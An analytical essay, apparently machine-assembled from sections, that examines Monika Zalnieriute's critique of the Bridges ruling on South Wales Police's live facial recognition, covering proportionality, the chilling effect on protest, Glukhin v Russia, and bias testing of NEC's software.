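# Monika Zalnieriute's "Burning Bridges" on police facial recognition in public spaces

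## The Bridges case and the thesis of the article

Monika Zalnieriute's *Burning Bridges* (2021), an article in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, examines R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police, a case about police use of live facial recognition. This software compares the faces of passers-by, in real time, with a list of people the police want to find. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The case was the world's first successful legal challenge to the technology.

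Zalnieriute is a legal scholar who works on technology, public law and human rights. She was a senior lecturer at UNSW Sydney when she wrote the article, and her profile at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel now lists her as a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow there. She and Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State* (2024), a collection on how public authorities across five continents use the technology and what new laws could prevent its harms.

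Zalnieriute thinks campaigners made too much of the Bridges ruling, which they greeted as a defeat for the police. She accepts that the judges limited the discretion of the police, who until then had decided for themselves whom to look for and where. But the judges did not object in principle to scanning crowds in public places, so in her view their ruling "legitimizes" the spread of surveillance in the long run. The title plays on the claimant's name. In her metaphor, burning the bridges means cutting the modern state off from its growing network of public surveillance, which she does not expect the ruling to do.

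She makes three complaints. The judges found the scanning proportionate because they weighed only the slight intrusion on Bridges himself, not the wider effect on the public, particularly on protest. They told the police to look into possible bias in the software, yet allowed the manufacturer to keep its workings secret. And they accepted that a police force's own published policy can count as law, which leaves each force free to write different rules.

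### How AFR Locate works

South Wales Police called its system AFR Locate. AFR stands for automated facial recognition, the judges' term for the technology, and the software was NeoFace Watch, a product of the Japanese company NEC. The Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), described six stages:

1. The police compile a watchlist, the set of face images against which the software will compare passers-by in that deployment. The software converts the facial features in each image into numerical values.
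2. A CCTV camera takes digital pictures of people as they pass through its field of view.
3. The software detects the faces in the footage and isolates each one.
4. It extracts the features of each face to make a biometric template, which is unique to that image.
5. It compares those features with the ones on the watchlist.
6. It gives each comparison a similarity score. The higher the number, the likelier it is that the two images show the same person. A threshold value determines when the software signals a match.

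If the threshold is too low, the software accepts weak resemblances and produces many false alerts, which are matches between images of two different people. If it is too high, the software misses people who are on the watchlist. The manufacturer generally suggests a value, but most systems let the user change it, so the error rate depends partly on the setting the police choose. South Wales Police's operating procedure capped the false alert rate at 1 in 1,000.

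After an alert, the system operator, who is a police officer, compares the two images and decides whether they show the same person. If the operator thinks they don't, nothing further happens. Otherwise, officers nearby may speak to the person and, where they have the legal power, search or arrest them.

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used the system about 50 times, mostly at concerts, matches and other big events, with cameras on police vehicles, poles or posts. The watchlists held between 400 and 800 people, mostly from custody photographs, though the technology allowed up to 2,000 images. The system could scan 50 faces a second, and the force meant to process as many people as it could. The judges put the total at around 500,000 faces. Liberty (2020), the civil liberties organisation that supported Bridges, reported this as 500,000 people, but the number of people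 may be lower because the cameras can capture the same person more than once.

The police had no interest in the overwhelming majority of these people. When the software finds no match, it deletes the face image and the template at once, before any officer can see them, and the Court of Appeal regarded this as a crucial safeguard. Zalnieriute mistakenly writes that the system deletes the video immediately. The force kept the CCTV footage for its standard 31 days, and it could keep an image that had set off an alert for up to 24 hours. If anything, the mistake weakens her case, because for a month the police had a recording of everyone who walked past.

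South Wales Police used facial recognition openly. It announced deployments on Facebook and Twitter, put large notices on its vans and about 100 metres from the cameras, and handed out cards. The judges still thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people scanned did not know it had happened.

### The two deployments in Cardiff

Bridges said that the cameras had filmed him twice. On 21 December 2017 South Wales Police parked a marked van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, and ran the system from 8 am to 4 pm. They used three watchlists. The first held one person suspected of a serious crime, the second held 382 people wanted on warrants, and the third held 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime in its area. The lists had 919 entries in total, more than the range of 400 to 800 that the judges gave for the trial. The software flagged ten possible matches,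 of which eight were correct and two were false. Officers did not intervene in one of the two false cases, which implies that they did in the other. Police made two arrests that day. Bridges said that he came within about ten feet of the van before he knew what it was.

The second deployment, on 27 March 2018, took place at a defence industry exhibition in the Motorpoint Arena, where Bridges had joined a protest against the arms trade. Protesters had caused criminal damage at the event in earlier years and made two hoax bomb calls. The police pointed their cameras at the entrance and again used three watchlists: people they had arrested at the previous year's exhibition, 347 people wanted on warrants and 161 suspects. This time there were no false alerts and no arrests. The software correctly matched one person, a woman with a suspended prison sentence for a false bomb report at the exhibition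 the year before. The operator's team told the officer in command of the event, who took no further action.

Because of the automatic deletion, South Wales Police could not check whether it had scanned Bridges on either day. The force accepted his word that it had, and nobody disputed his right to sue.

### The claim and the Article 8 test

Bridges filed his claim in October 2018, against both deployments and against the force's continuing use of the system. He relied on human rights, data protection and equality law, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2019). His original claim also alleged breaches of Articles 10 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect freedom of expression and freedom of assembly and association, but he did not pursue that part. So although one of the two deployments took place at a protest, neither court ruled on whether face scanning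 interferes with the right to protest. Zalnieriute, whose main objection is about protest, concedes that this may be why the appeal judges said so little about it.

What remained of the human rights claim rested on Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life. The state may interfere with that right if the interference passes a test in three steps:

- It must be in accordance with the law. It has to rest on published rules that are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.
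- It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as the prevention of crime.
- It must be necessary and proportionate, which means that its aim justifies it and that it strikes a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests.

The order of the steps matters because an interference without a proper basis in law is a breach however useful or mild it is, and a court that finds such a breach need not consider proportionality. Bridges did not dispute that the police had a legitimate aim, so the parties argued about whether the interference had a proper legal basis and whether it was proportionate.

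### Defeat in the High Court

Two High Court judges dismissed the whole claim on 4 September 2019. But they agreed with Bridges, in a finding that was not overturned, that Article 8 protects everyone whose face the software scans, even if the system holds the data only for a moment and people show their faces in public anyway.

The judges then found the interference justified. The rules consisted of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, the Home Office's Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, to which chief constables must have regard, and South Wales Police's own policies. The judges thought that these, taken together, were clear enough. They also found that both deployments had been open and limited in time and area, and had struck a fair balance. They rejected the data protection claims. Bridges had also relied on the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due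 regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, but the judges found that the force had complied with it.

### Five grounds of appeal

Three judges of the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in June 2020. They gave a unanimous judgment on 11 August, and the court's *Press Summary* (2020) sets out the result on each ground.

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In accordance with the law | The rules on AFR Locate did not meet the Article 8 standard | Succeeded: officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the system |
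| 2. Proportionality | The High Court should have counted the effect on everyone scanned, not on Bridges alone | Failed: the possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| 3. Data protection impact assessment | The force's assessment rested on errors of law | Succeeded: the force had assumed that it was complying with Article 8 |
| 4. Policy document | The High Court should have ruled on whether the force's policy on sensitive data was adequate | Failed: the High Court had no need to decide the point |
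| 5. Public sector equality duty | The force had not properly considered indirect discrimination | Succeeded: it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased |

The judges did not strictly need to decide ground 2 once ground 1 had succeeded, but they did so because they had heard full argument on it. Zalnieriute objects most to this part of the judgment.

Ground 4 failed largely because of timing. Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force on 25 May of that year. For later use of the technology, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, had not yet published guidance on such documents when the High Court heard the case. She published it in November 2019, and South Wales Police then revised its policy.

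### Why the impact assessment failed

The force lost on Ground 3 for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its paperwork. Under section 64 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a body must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The body must assess those risks and set out how it will deal with them. The High Court considered version 5.4 of the force's assessment, dated 11 October 2018. Bridges objected that the police had written it without recognising that they were processing sensitive data about members of the public or interfering with those people's Article 8 rights.

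The Court of Appeal thought some of the criticism unfair. The force had acknowledged in the document that people might find the technology intrusive, discussed Article 8, and said openly that it intended to process as many individuals as possible. But the force wrongly concluded that its planned use of AFR Locate would meet the requirements of Article 8. The judges had just held under ground 1 that it did not, because the rules left too much to the discretion of individual officers. The police had therefore neither assessed the risks of that discretion nor planned measures against them.

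So the outcome of ground 3 depends on ground 1. A police force can answer both by tightening its rules on watchlists and locations and rewriting its assessment to match. This supports Zalnieriute's view that the judges asked for rather little.

Zalnieriute's account of this ground is less reliable in two places. Her introduction says that the force failed to carry out a proper impact assessment and "thus" breached the equality duty, but these were separate breaches of separate Acts. She also says the judges rejected the complaint that the police had ignored the risks to free expression and assembly. The judges put that complaint aside because it fell outside the ground of appeal, and did not decide whether it was right.

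### The declaration

Bridges had originally asked for damages as well. By the end both sides agreed that he needed only a declaration, a formal statement by the court of where the law had been broken. They could not agree on the wording, and the judges chose the draft put forward by South Wales Police as the more accurate reflection of their judgment. It has three parts:

- The use of live facial recognition on the two dates, "and on an ongoing basis", was not in accordance with the law for the purposes of Article 8.
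- As a consequence, the impact assessment for the force's ongoing use did not comply with section 64.
- The force did not comply with the public sector equality duty before or during its use of the technology, on the two dates or since.

There was no order to stop, and proportionality does not appear.

### How each side described the outcome

Liberty announced a "ground-breaking victory", said that South Wales Police must halt its trial, and called on the government to ban the technology. Bridges was delighted that the court had agreed that facial recognition "clearly threatens our rights". Liberty was right that the trial had to stop in its existing form, because the declaration covered ongoing use. But the judges had not supported a ban, and the force could start again under better rules.

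South Wales Police lost on three of the five grounds and did not appeal. Its chief constable, Matt Jukes, called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with", according to Biometric Update's *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*. His deputy, Jeremy Vaughan, the national police lead on facial recognition, found nothing in it that fundamentally undermined the use of the technology. The force also pointed to its results, which Government Transformation's *Judge strikes down use of facial recognition technology by police* reported as 61 arrests from live deployments.

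The police had reason to be content with the judgment. Both sides had conducted the case cooperatively, to get early guidance on the law before any national use of the technology. A note from the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, says the police did not appeal further because the judges had asked for more specific rules and more work on bias, both of which a force can supply.

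Others shared the police's reading. In *Police use of facial recognition found 'unlawful' in court*, Tim James-Matthews, a barrister at Matrix Chambers, where Bridges's own counsel practised, told Computer Weekly that the problem was a lack of regulation rather than anything particular to the technology. On the legal blog Inforrm, Hugh Tomlinson QC, of the same chambers, agreed with Liberty that it had won a major victory, but expected this to be only the first round of a long struggle. A year later, in *A Landmark Victory Against Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021), Liberty's lawyer in the case, Megan Goulding, still called the wider consequences uncertain.

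Zalnieriute opens her article with two quotations, one from Bridges on the threat to people's rights and one from South Wales Police on its plans to continue. She thinks the police understood the ruling better than Bridges did, and the terms of the declaration give her a good case. South Wales Police could fix a defect in its rules by writing new ones. If Bridges had won on proportionality, the force would have had to change how it scanned crowds or stop scanning them.

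## Proportionality: whether small intrusions on many people add up

The judges discussed proportionality in fourteen paragraphs of the Bridges judgment, but this did not affect the result because Bridges had already won on the legal basis. Such remarks can persuade later English courts but do not bind them. Zalnieriute calls the judges' decision to address proportionality "an unexpected move".

### The Bank Mellat test

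To decide whether an interference with a Convention right is proportionate, British courts ask four questions. They take them from Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2), a 2013 Supreme Court case about sanctions on an Iranian bank:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
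4. In view of all this, and of how severe the consequences are, does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community?

Only the fourth question was in dispute on appeal. Nobody contested the first two, and Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires QC, made no submissions on the third. The Court of Appeal therefore did not consider whether South Wales Police could have found the people it wanted by less intrusive means, such as shorter watchlists. Zalnieriute writes that the court found the technology "necessary and proportionate", but only the High Court had ruled on whether less intrusive means would have been enough.

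### How the judges answered the fourth question

Squires accepted that an appeal of this kind is a review, in which the judges could ask whether the High Court had gone wrong but could not redo the balancing themselves. The High Court had relied on the fact that, in the two Cardiff deployments, the police used the system openly, for "a limited time" and over "a limited footprint", to look for particular people. It had also given the police credit for their results, and noted that they had arrested nobody by mistake and that the software had discarded Bridges's data almost instantly.

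Squires objected that the benefit side of the balance should include what the police expected to gain as well as what they did gain. The Court of Appeal thought this might be right, but pointed out that it would help the police. He also argued that the other side should include the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. He cited Supreme Court judgments that referred to the effect on a claimant "and others in her position", or on "the persons to whom it applies". The court replied that a human rights question cannot depend on whether an earlier judge used the singular or the plural. It then gave two further reasons for rejecting the argument.

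The judges' first reason was that Bridges had complained about what the police did to him, on two occasions. They accepted that it may well be right to weigh the effect on everyone concerned when a claimant attacks a general measure, such as a policy or a piece of legislation. Their second reason was that the effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges. In their view, a very slight impact does not carry more weight because other people experience it too, and the balance is "not a question of simple multiplication".

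The first reason is odd because Bridges's claim also challenged the force's ongoing use of the system, and the declaration he won covers that use. The judges therefore treated the claim as general when they considered the legal basis and as narrow when they considered proportionality. They did so because his lawyers mentioned ongoing use in ground 1 of the appeal but only the deployments of December 2017 and March 2018 in ground 2.

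### Adding up small intrusions

Zalnieriute argues that surveillance of public space is one large harm to the population, a sum "arguably greater than its parts". She objects that the judges saw it as a set of small, separate harms to individuals.

She could have put her argument more strongly. A court already adds up the benefits to the community, counting every arrest and every crime prevented. A force that scans ten times as many people can expect to make more arrests. If the court weighs the total benefit against the effect on a single passer-by, the case for scanning gets stronger as the police scan more people. It is then hard to see how any amount of scanning could be disproportionate, provided that each scan is brief.

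The usual reply is that rights belong to individuals. They protect each person from having to bear too much for everyone else's sake, and someone who loses almost nothing is not worse off because a stranger has also lost almost nothing. This view is respectable, but the judges did not hold it consistently. They said that a court might count the other people affected when the challenge is to a general policy, and there is no reason to do so if extra people never add weight.

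The judgment is also hard to reconcile with two earlier cases. In S and Marper v United Kingdom (2008), the European Court of Human Rights objected to the "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of fingerprints and DNA from people who had never been convicted. In Tele2 and Watson, the EU's Court of Justice set strict conditions on the mass retention of communications data. The Court of Appeal in Bridges put both cases aside under ground 1, partly because their reasoning was about proportionality, but did not return to them when it considered proportionality. It would probably have distinguished both, since AFR Locate deletes the data of people who are not on a watchlist. Still, the number of people affected mattered in those cases, and the court did not explain why it should not also matter in Cardiff.

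### Judging a power by its reach

Zalnieriute also complains that the judges dismissed the wider risks as "hypothetical". They used that word when discussing ground 1, the legal basis, but she quotes it in her discussion of proportionality. Squires had asked them to imagine that the police connected the country's CCTV network to AFR Locate and could follow a person's movements from place to place. He relied on Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, who had written that the legality of a power depends on its "potential reach" and not on how the authorities use it.

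The Court of Appeal refused to consider the scenario. It noted that Lord Kerr had been dissenting and that the European Court of Human Rights usually confines its rulings to the facts before it. The appeal was about local use by one force, and a court could rule on any different use if the police adopted it in future.

Waiting may give the police time to build the system. Zalnieriute cites an estimate of 5.9 million CCTV cameras in the United Kingdom, as well as London police plans to combine facial recognition with CCTV and number-plate cameras. Connecting software to existing cameras is a much smaller step than putting up a new network. Besides, people are unlikely to sue if they don't know the police are tracking them.

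Yet the judges did consider reach in a more limited sense. Under ground 1, South Wales Police lost because of the discretion its rules allowed over watchlists and locations, and the judges did not ask whether any officer had abused it. But they would not rule on a different system that nobody had yet built.

Zalnieriute's abstract misstates the judgment when it says the court held facial recognition in public spaces acceptable "even to identify and track the movement of very large numbers of people". Mass tracking was a scenario Squires raised and the judges declined to discuss, and AFR Locate could not have followed ordinary passers-by because it deleted their templates at once. Her introduction repeats the claim, although she later describes the judgment as "narrowly confined" to Bridges's own experience. Police could not cite the judgment as approval for tracking people through linked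 cameras, but they could cite it to support scanning a crowd against a watchlist for a few hours, which is still very useful to them.

### The harm to protest

Zalnieriute's best argument is about protest, although she does not separate it from her argument about adding up small intrusions. Many protesters feel safe because they are anonymous in the crowd. If the police can identify each of them, some will stay at home. This is a chilling effect, in which people refrain from lawful speech or protest because they believe that someone is watching.

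People who stay home from a protest never pass a camera, so they lose no privacy and would not appear in a count of the people scanned. Some of the loss falls on the protesters who do attend, who have fewer people beside them, and some on the public, which hears less dissent. The judges would have missed this harm even if they had accepted Squires's multiplication.

The judges did not hear the argument, because Bridges had dropped his claims about expression and assembly. In their defence, courts decide the case the parties bring. The police had no occasion to answer a claim about protest, and no court had tested evidence on it. Zalnieriute replies only that the judgment understates the effects of surveillance, whatever the reason. A better reply would be that the judges did not need to rule on proportionality, and if they could not consider protest, they could have left the question for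 a case that raised protest. However, both sides had asked for early guidance, and the court gave it on ground 2.

#### The evidence for a chilling effect

Zalnieriute writes that people are less likely to share their opinions, online and offline, "when they feel they are in the minority and feel monitored". The studies cited for this claim support some parts of it better than others. Those on monitoring mostly concern the internet. Jonathon Penney found that after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, people read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Elizabeth Stoycheff studied whether people would voice minority opinions on Facebook when they knew that the government might be monitoring them. In a survey for the writers' organisation PEN, American authors reported whether they censored themselves.

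For offline behaviour, Zalnieriute cites work from 1997 and 2000 on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them. This research is about the fear of being in a minority, not cameras, and the 1997 review, by Carroll Glynn and colleagues, found only a very small effect.

Her examples from actual protests have a different weakness, which is that they do not show how many people stayed away. She reports that police probably used facial recognition at Black Lives Matter protests in Oakland and Baltimore, and that demonstrators in Hong Kong cut down "smart lampposts" that they suspected of containing it. These cases suggest that the police are interested in protesters' faces. The Hong Kong authorities denied that the lampposts recognised faces, so that example also suggests that people react to what they believe about a camera, whether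 or not they are right.

Scanning at a demonstration plausibly deters some people, and the online studies make this more plausible. But a court would want to know how many people it deters, and whether a van with a notice on it has the same effect as secret monitoring. Zalnieriute's evidence is not enough to settle either question.

#### How her view developed

Three years later, Zalnieriute focused on protest in *Power and Protest* (2024), her chapter in the Cambridge handbook. She presents anonymity as part of a bargain in which protesters give up their individual voices to join a collective one, and in return nobody singles them out. Facial recognition lets the state pick individuals out of the crowd and punish them one by one. It also forces protesters to choose between wearing a mask and risking arrest, or going without one and letting the cameras take their biometric data.

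The chapter draws on more cases. In India, police screened the crowd at a prime ministerial rally in December 2019 against a set of images that included "habitual protesters". In Chile, the government used cameras in stations and on street corners to identify demonstrators during the unrest of 2019 and 2020, and after public criticism announced that it would suspend them. Zalnieriute is now much firmer about Hong Kong, writing that the police used facial recognition to identify protesters and track their movements.

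Her proposed remedies also changed. In 2021 she wanted national legislation and open-source software, and thought a British bill for a moratorium was unlikely to pass. By 2024 she doubted that privacy law was adequate, though she mostly discusses the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which courts have applied far more narrowly than Article 8. *Power and Protest* calls for binding human rights duties on the companies that supply the technology, and for a ban on police use in public spaces, "or at least suspension", until someone has independently examined its discriminatory effects. Suspension on those terms does not fit her argument very well, because if the harm is the loss of anonymity, an unbiased system would do just as much damage.

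### Glukhin v Russia

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights supported Zalnieriute's position, which the English judges had not done. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) concerned a man who had demonstrated alone with a banner and a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. The authorities convicted him of an administrative offence because he had not notified them beforehand. According to Zalnieriute's (2023) comment on the case in the American Journal of International Law, he said that the police identified him from a public Telegram channel and CCTV in the underground, then used live facial recognition a few days later to find and arrest him.

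The European Court of Human Rights found breaches of Article 10, on freedom of expression, and Article 8, on private life. It described the technology as "highly intrusive" and said that using it to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect on expression and assembly. The important point for Zalnieriute is that the court considered this effect under Article 8. A future claimant in Britain could therefore argue that the effect on protest should be weighed under Article 8, and British judges would have to take the ruling into account, though they need not follow it.

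But Glukhin's situation was very different from Bridges's. The Russian police singled out, traced and prosecuted Glukhin for a peaceful protest. In Cardiff the software compared Bridges's face with a watchlist and discarded his data, and no officer tried to identify him. The Russian rules were also much looser. They put no limits on the situations or purposes for which the police could use the technology, as the legal scholar Kanstantsin Dzehtsiarou points out in *Human rights limitations to face recognition technology* (2024). He adds that the court considered lawfulness, legitimate aim and necessity together, so it is hard to tell how much of the result depended on the bad rules and how much on the scanning itself. Russia had left the Convention by the time of the judgment.

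The court also did not decide whether live facial recognition is in itself incompatible with the Convention. Cristina Cocito, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, criticises this omission in a blog post that her research centre summarises in *New publication Glukhin v Russia*. The case is good authority against using facial recognition to track down peaceful demonstrators. Zalnieriute can also use it to argue against scanning a crowd that walks past a police van, protesters included, but it does not settle whether such scanning is compatible with the Convention.

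### Fixed cameras and the "limited footprint"

The High Court based its finding of a fair balance partly on the use of a single van in a shopping street for eight hours and one day of scanning outside an arena. London's Metropolitan Police has since mounted fixed cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, in the south of the city. It monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to stop anyone who matched. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed the cameras in a six-month pilot, and the police made 173 arrests. South Wales Police took two years and about 50 deployments to scan a similar number of faces.

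Tom Foot's *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (2026) reported that the Met would put up dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. Even at 200,000 a day, the cameras would scan more faces within three days than the whole South Wales trial did. In October, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) listed reports that permanent cameras would begin scanning shoppers in Oxford Street in December. The British Transport Police has announced that it will extend its trial to London Underground stations.

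The benefits have grown as well. In South Wales between January and August 2019, the police identified one person for arrest for roughly every 5,600 faces, calculated from the figures in *Power and Protest*. In Croydon they made one arrest for about every 2,700 people who passed, and those arrested included a registered sex offender who was later sent to prison for two years. The Metropolitan Police Commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that policing will fail unless the police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). A court would have to weigh all this too.

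Still, "limited time" and "limited footprint" are poor descriptions of permanent cameras in one of London's busiest streets. This weakens the police's case even if a court refuses to add up the effects on different people. Someone who works in Oxford Street may pass the cameras twice every working day for years, and the Bridges judgment does not prevent a court from counting that burden on one individual. But the Metropolitan Police describes live facial recognition as a way to help officers find people on a watchlist, and fixed cameras do not by themselves turn it into the mass tracking that Squires described, which would record everyone's movements.

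A challenge to the policy behind such cameras would also be a challenge to a general measure, and the Court of Appeal accepted that the effect on everyone might count in a challenge of that kind. No British court has yet had to decide whether it does. Thompson and Carlo, who challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy in court in 2026, chose not to argue proportionality.

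## Bias testing and commercial secrecy

Bridges won his equality claim, which was that South Wales Police had never properly checked whether AFR Locate made more mistakes about women and people from ethnic minorities. Nobody in the case alleged that the software was biased. He brought the claim under the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which covers equality of opportunity and good relations between groups as well as discrimination. He made no claim under the parts of the Act that forbid discrimination itself.

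### A duty to find out

The Court of Appeal traced the duty to the 1999 report of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which had found institutional racism. Parliament responded by requiring public bodies to think about race before they act, without waiting for somebody to prove discrimination. The duty covers only how a body reaches its decision. The body must consider equality before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy lasts, "with rigour, and with an open mind". It must take reasonable steps to get any relevant information it lacks, and it cannot delegate the duty. It may then decide for itself how much weight to give the result.

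South Wales Police wrote one equality assessment, in April 2017, and never followed it up. The High Court saw "an air of unreality" in Bridges's complaint because there was no firm evidence that the software was biased. The appeal judges disagreed, since the duty exists to stop a public body from overlooking such evidence. They were also unpersuaded by the force's practice of having an officer check each match. That check doesn't reveal whether the software is biased, and people make mistakes about faces too, as when the Metropolitan Police stopped Shaun Thompson in London. The force was only running a trial, but the judges thought that, if anything, a trial is when a public body most needs the information.

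A police force therefore cannot rely on a lack of evidence of bias if it never looked for any. But if it tests the software, finds a difference between groups and weighs it properly, it can use the software without breaching section 149. Anyone objecting to the difference would then have to sue the force for discrimination.

### What 290 alerts could not show

South Wales Police relied on a review by one of its officers, PC Dominic Edgell, who went through the alerts from about a year of deployments up to June 2018.

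| | Alerts | True | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| Total | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

The figures for women look worse, but Edgell explained that many of their false alerts were matches to two people with very generic features. The manufacturer calls such people "lambs". Edgell classed 98% of the people in the true alerts and 98.5% of those in the false alerts as white north European, and concluded that he had seen no bias.

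His figures cannot support that conclusion. A group's false alert rate is its number of false alerts divided by the number of its members who passed the cameras, and Edgell did not know the second number. Suppose a system produces 100 false alerts, 98 for white people and 2 for Black people. If 98,000 white people and 2,000 Black people walked past, the rate is 1 in 1,000 for both groups. If 99,800 white people and 200 Black people walked past, the police would have the same list of alerts, but the rate would be about 1 in 1,000 for white people and 1 in 100 for Black people.

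The percentages for men and women also depend on how many wanted people of each sex walked past. If few women on the watchlist did, the system would make few correct alerts for women, and a large share of its alerts for them would be false even if the software were equally accurate for both sexes.

The force could not supply the missing numbers because AFR Locate deleted unmatched faces at once. The judges valued this deletion highly as a privacy safeguard, but it also destroyed the data needed to check for bias. The judges held that the software still needed testing, even though they accepted that the force could not have this information.

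It is a little too strong to call estimating the racial make-up of the crowd "impossible". South Wales Police kept its CCTV footage for 31 days, and staff could have made an estimate from samples. But police officers would have had to sort passers-by into races by eye, which would not have been better for privacy. It is better to test the software on people who have agreed to take part.

### The dispute over training data

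Bridges's expert witness, Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, focused on the large collections of face images that developers use to train facial recognition software. If the mix of people in a collection is unbalanced, the software may produce more false alerts, or miss more true matches, for a particular group. Jain said that ruling out bias would require knowing, at a minimum, how many men, women and people of different races the collection contained. South Wales Police apparently did not know what was in the collection used to train its software.

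Paul Roberts, who worked for a subsidiary of NEC, the manufacturer, said the training dataset contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. But he would not disclose its exact make-up, size or sources, saying they were commercially sensitive. Jain said such assurances were not enough, and conceded that without the data he could not say whether AFR Locate discriminated.

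The judges did not decide between the two experts. They observed that the police had obtained Roberts's statement because Bridges had sued, not to fulfil their duty. NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", they said, but it did not enable the force to fulfil its own duty. A force whose supplier refuses to disclose the data must therefore find another way to check the software, or risk breaking the law by using it.

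### The case for open-source software

Zalnieriute welcomes this part of the ruling because it makes the police responsible for scrutinising what they buy. She suggests that commercial secrecy could rule out the technology altogether if it prevents a force from meeting this duty. She criticises the judges for not saying which checks would satisfy the duty. She asks whether review by an independent board with access to the software would be enough, and doubts that any board could vouch for a system when nobody can know how it works.

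Zalnieriute says the judges thought a review of the training data and regular audits could be sufficient. In the paragraph she cites, the judges mention neither. They say only that the force had never satisfied itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification". The standard is therefore even vaguer than she suggests, which helps her argument.

Zalnieriute's model for reform is the original draft of House Bill 1655, introduced in Washington State in 2019. The draft banned non-disclosure terms. It also required suppliers to make automated decision systems, and the data used in them, freely available for testing by public agencies and independent third parties before, during and after deployment. Legislators replaced it with a version that had neither provision, and she thinks this was probably due to industry pressure. She would go further than the draft, with transparent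 contracts and a rule that police use only open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect.

The draft bill is more useful than her own proposal. The source code of a facial recognition system does not show how often the system is wrong about Black women. The error rate depends on numerical values the software acquires in training, on the threshold and on the watchlist, and the only practical way to measure it is to run the system on many faces. Outsiders can do this without reading the code if the supplier lets them use the software. Open source would still let anyone run a test, not just a laboratory the police had chosen, and researchers who also had the training data could look for the cause of any difference in error rates.

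Zalnieriute's explanation for minorities' higher rate of false alerts is doubtful. She attributes it partly to training data from arrest photographs, in which minorities are over-represented, but software usually makes fewer errors about groups that are plentiful in its training data. Arrest photographs matter more for their use in police watchlists, because a passer-by is more likely to trigger a false alert when more people on the list resemble that person.

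### The first National Physical Laboratory test

In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested a newer version of the NEC software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The laboratory recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76 from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets (Mansfield, 2023, *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*). They each walked past police cameras about ten times, during four deployments in London and one in Queen Street, Cardiff, where Bridges had come across the van. Staff scanned a barcode after every walk, so they knew who had passed and how often.

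The laboratory then replayed the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It added the participants' own photographs to measure how often the software recognised someone on a watchlist, and left them out to measure false alerts. It ignored matches for ordinary passers-by, because nobody could say whether those were correct. None of this required the source code or the training data, though NEC wrote a program for the parts of the study that used still photographs.

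At the default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised people on 89% of their walks. With a watchlist of 10,000, it would produce about one false alert for every 6,000 people who were not on the list. At lower thresholds, false alerts became more common, and most of them involved Black participants. The table shows how many people in each group set off at least one false alert against the full set of photographs, using the original face-detection settings.

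| Threshold | Asian (26% of walks) | Black (29%) | White (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Mansfield considered the system equitable at thresholds of 0.60 and above, and recommended that the police use those thresholds where possible. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, he told a parliamentary committee in May 2023 that he believed the police did not use lower ones. The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) objected that the software was still biased and that the police could only mitigate the bias through their choice of settings. The objection has merit because officers can change the threshold.

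"Equitable" also means less than it seems to, because the laboratory used the word for any difference that was not statistically significant, and six people are too few to show much. For a London watchlist of 10,000 at a threshold of 0.60, its own estimates of the false alert rate were about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and 1 in 4,700 for Black women, against less than 1 in 10,000 for white people, though these rest on a handful of participants. Such rates matter more as crowds grow. If fixed cameras scan 200,000 faces a day, a rate of 1 in 6,000 means about 33 false alerts daily. With a watchlist of 1,000, typical of South Wales, the estimated rate was below 1 in 30,000 for every group even at a threshold of 0.56, so shortening the watchlist protects people, as raising the threshold does.

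### The Police National Database

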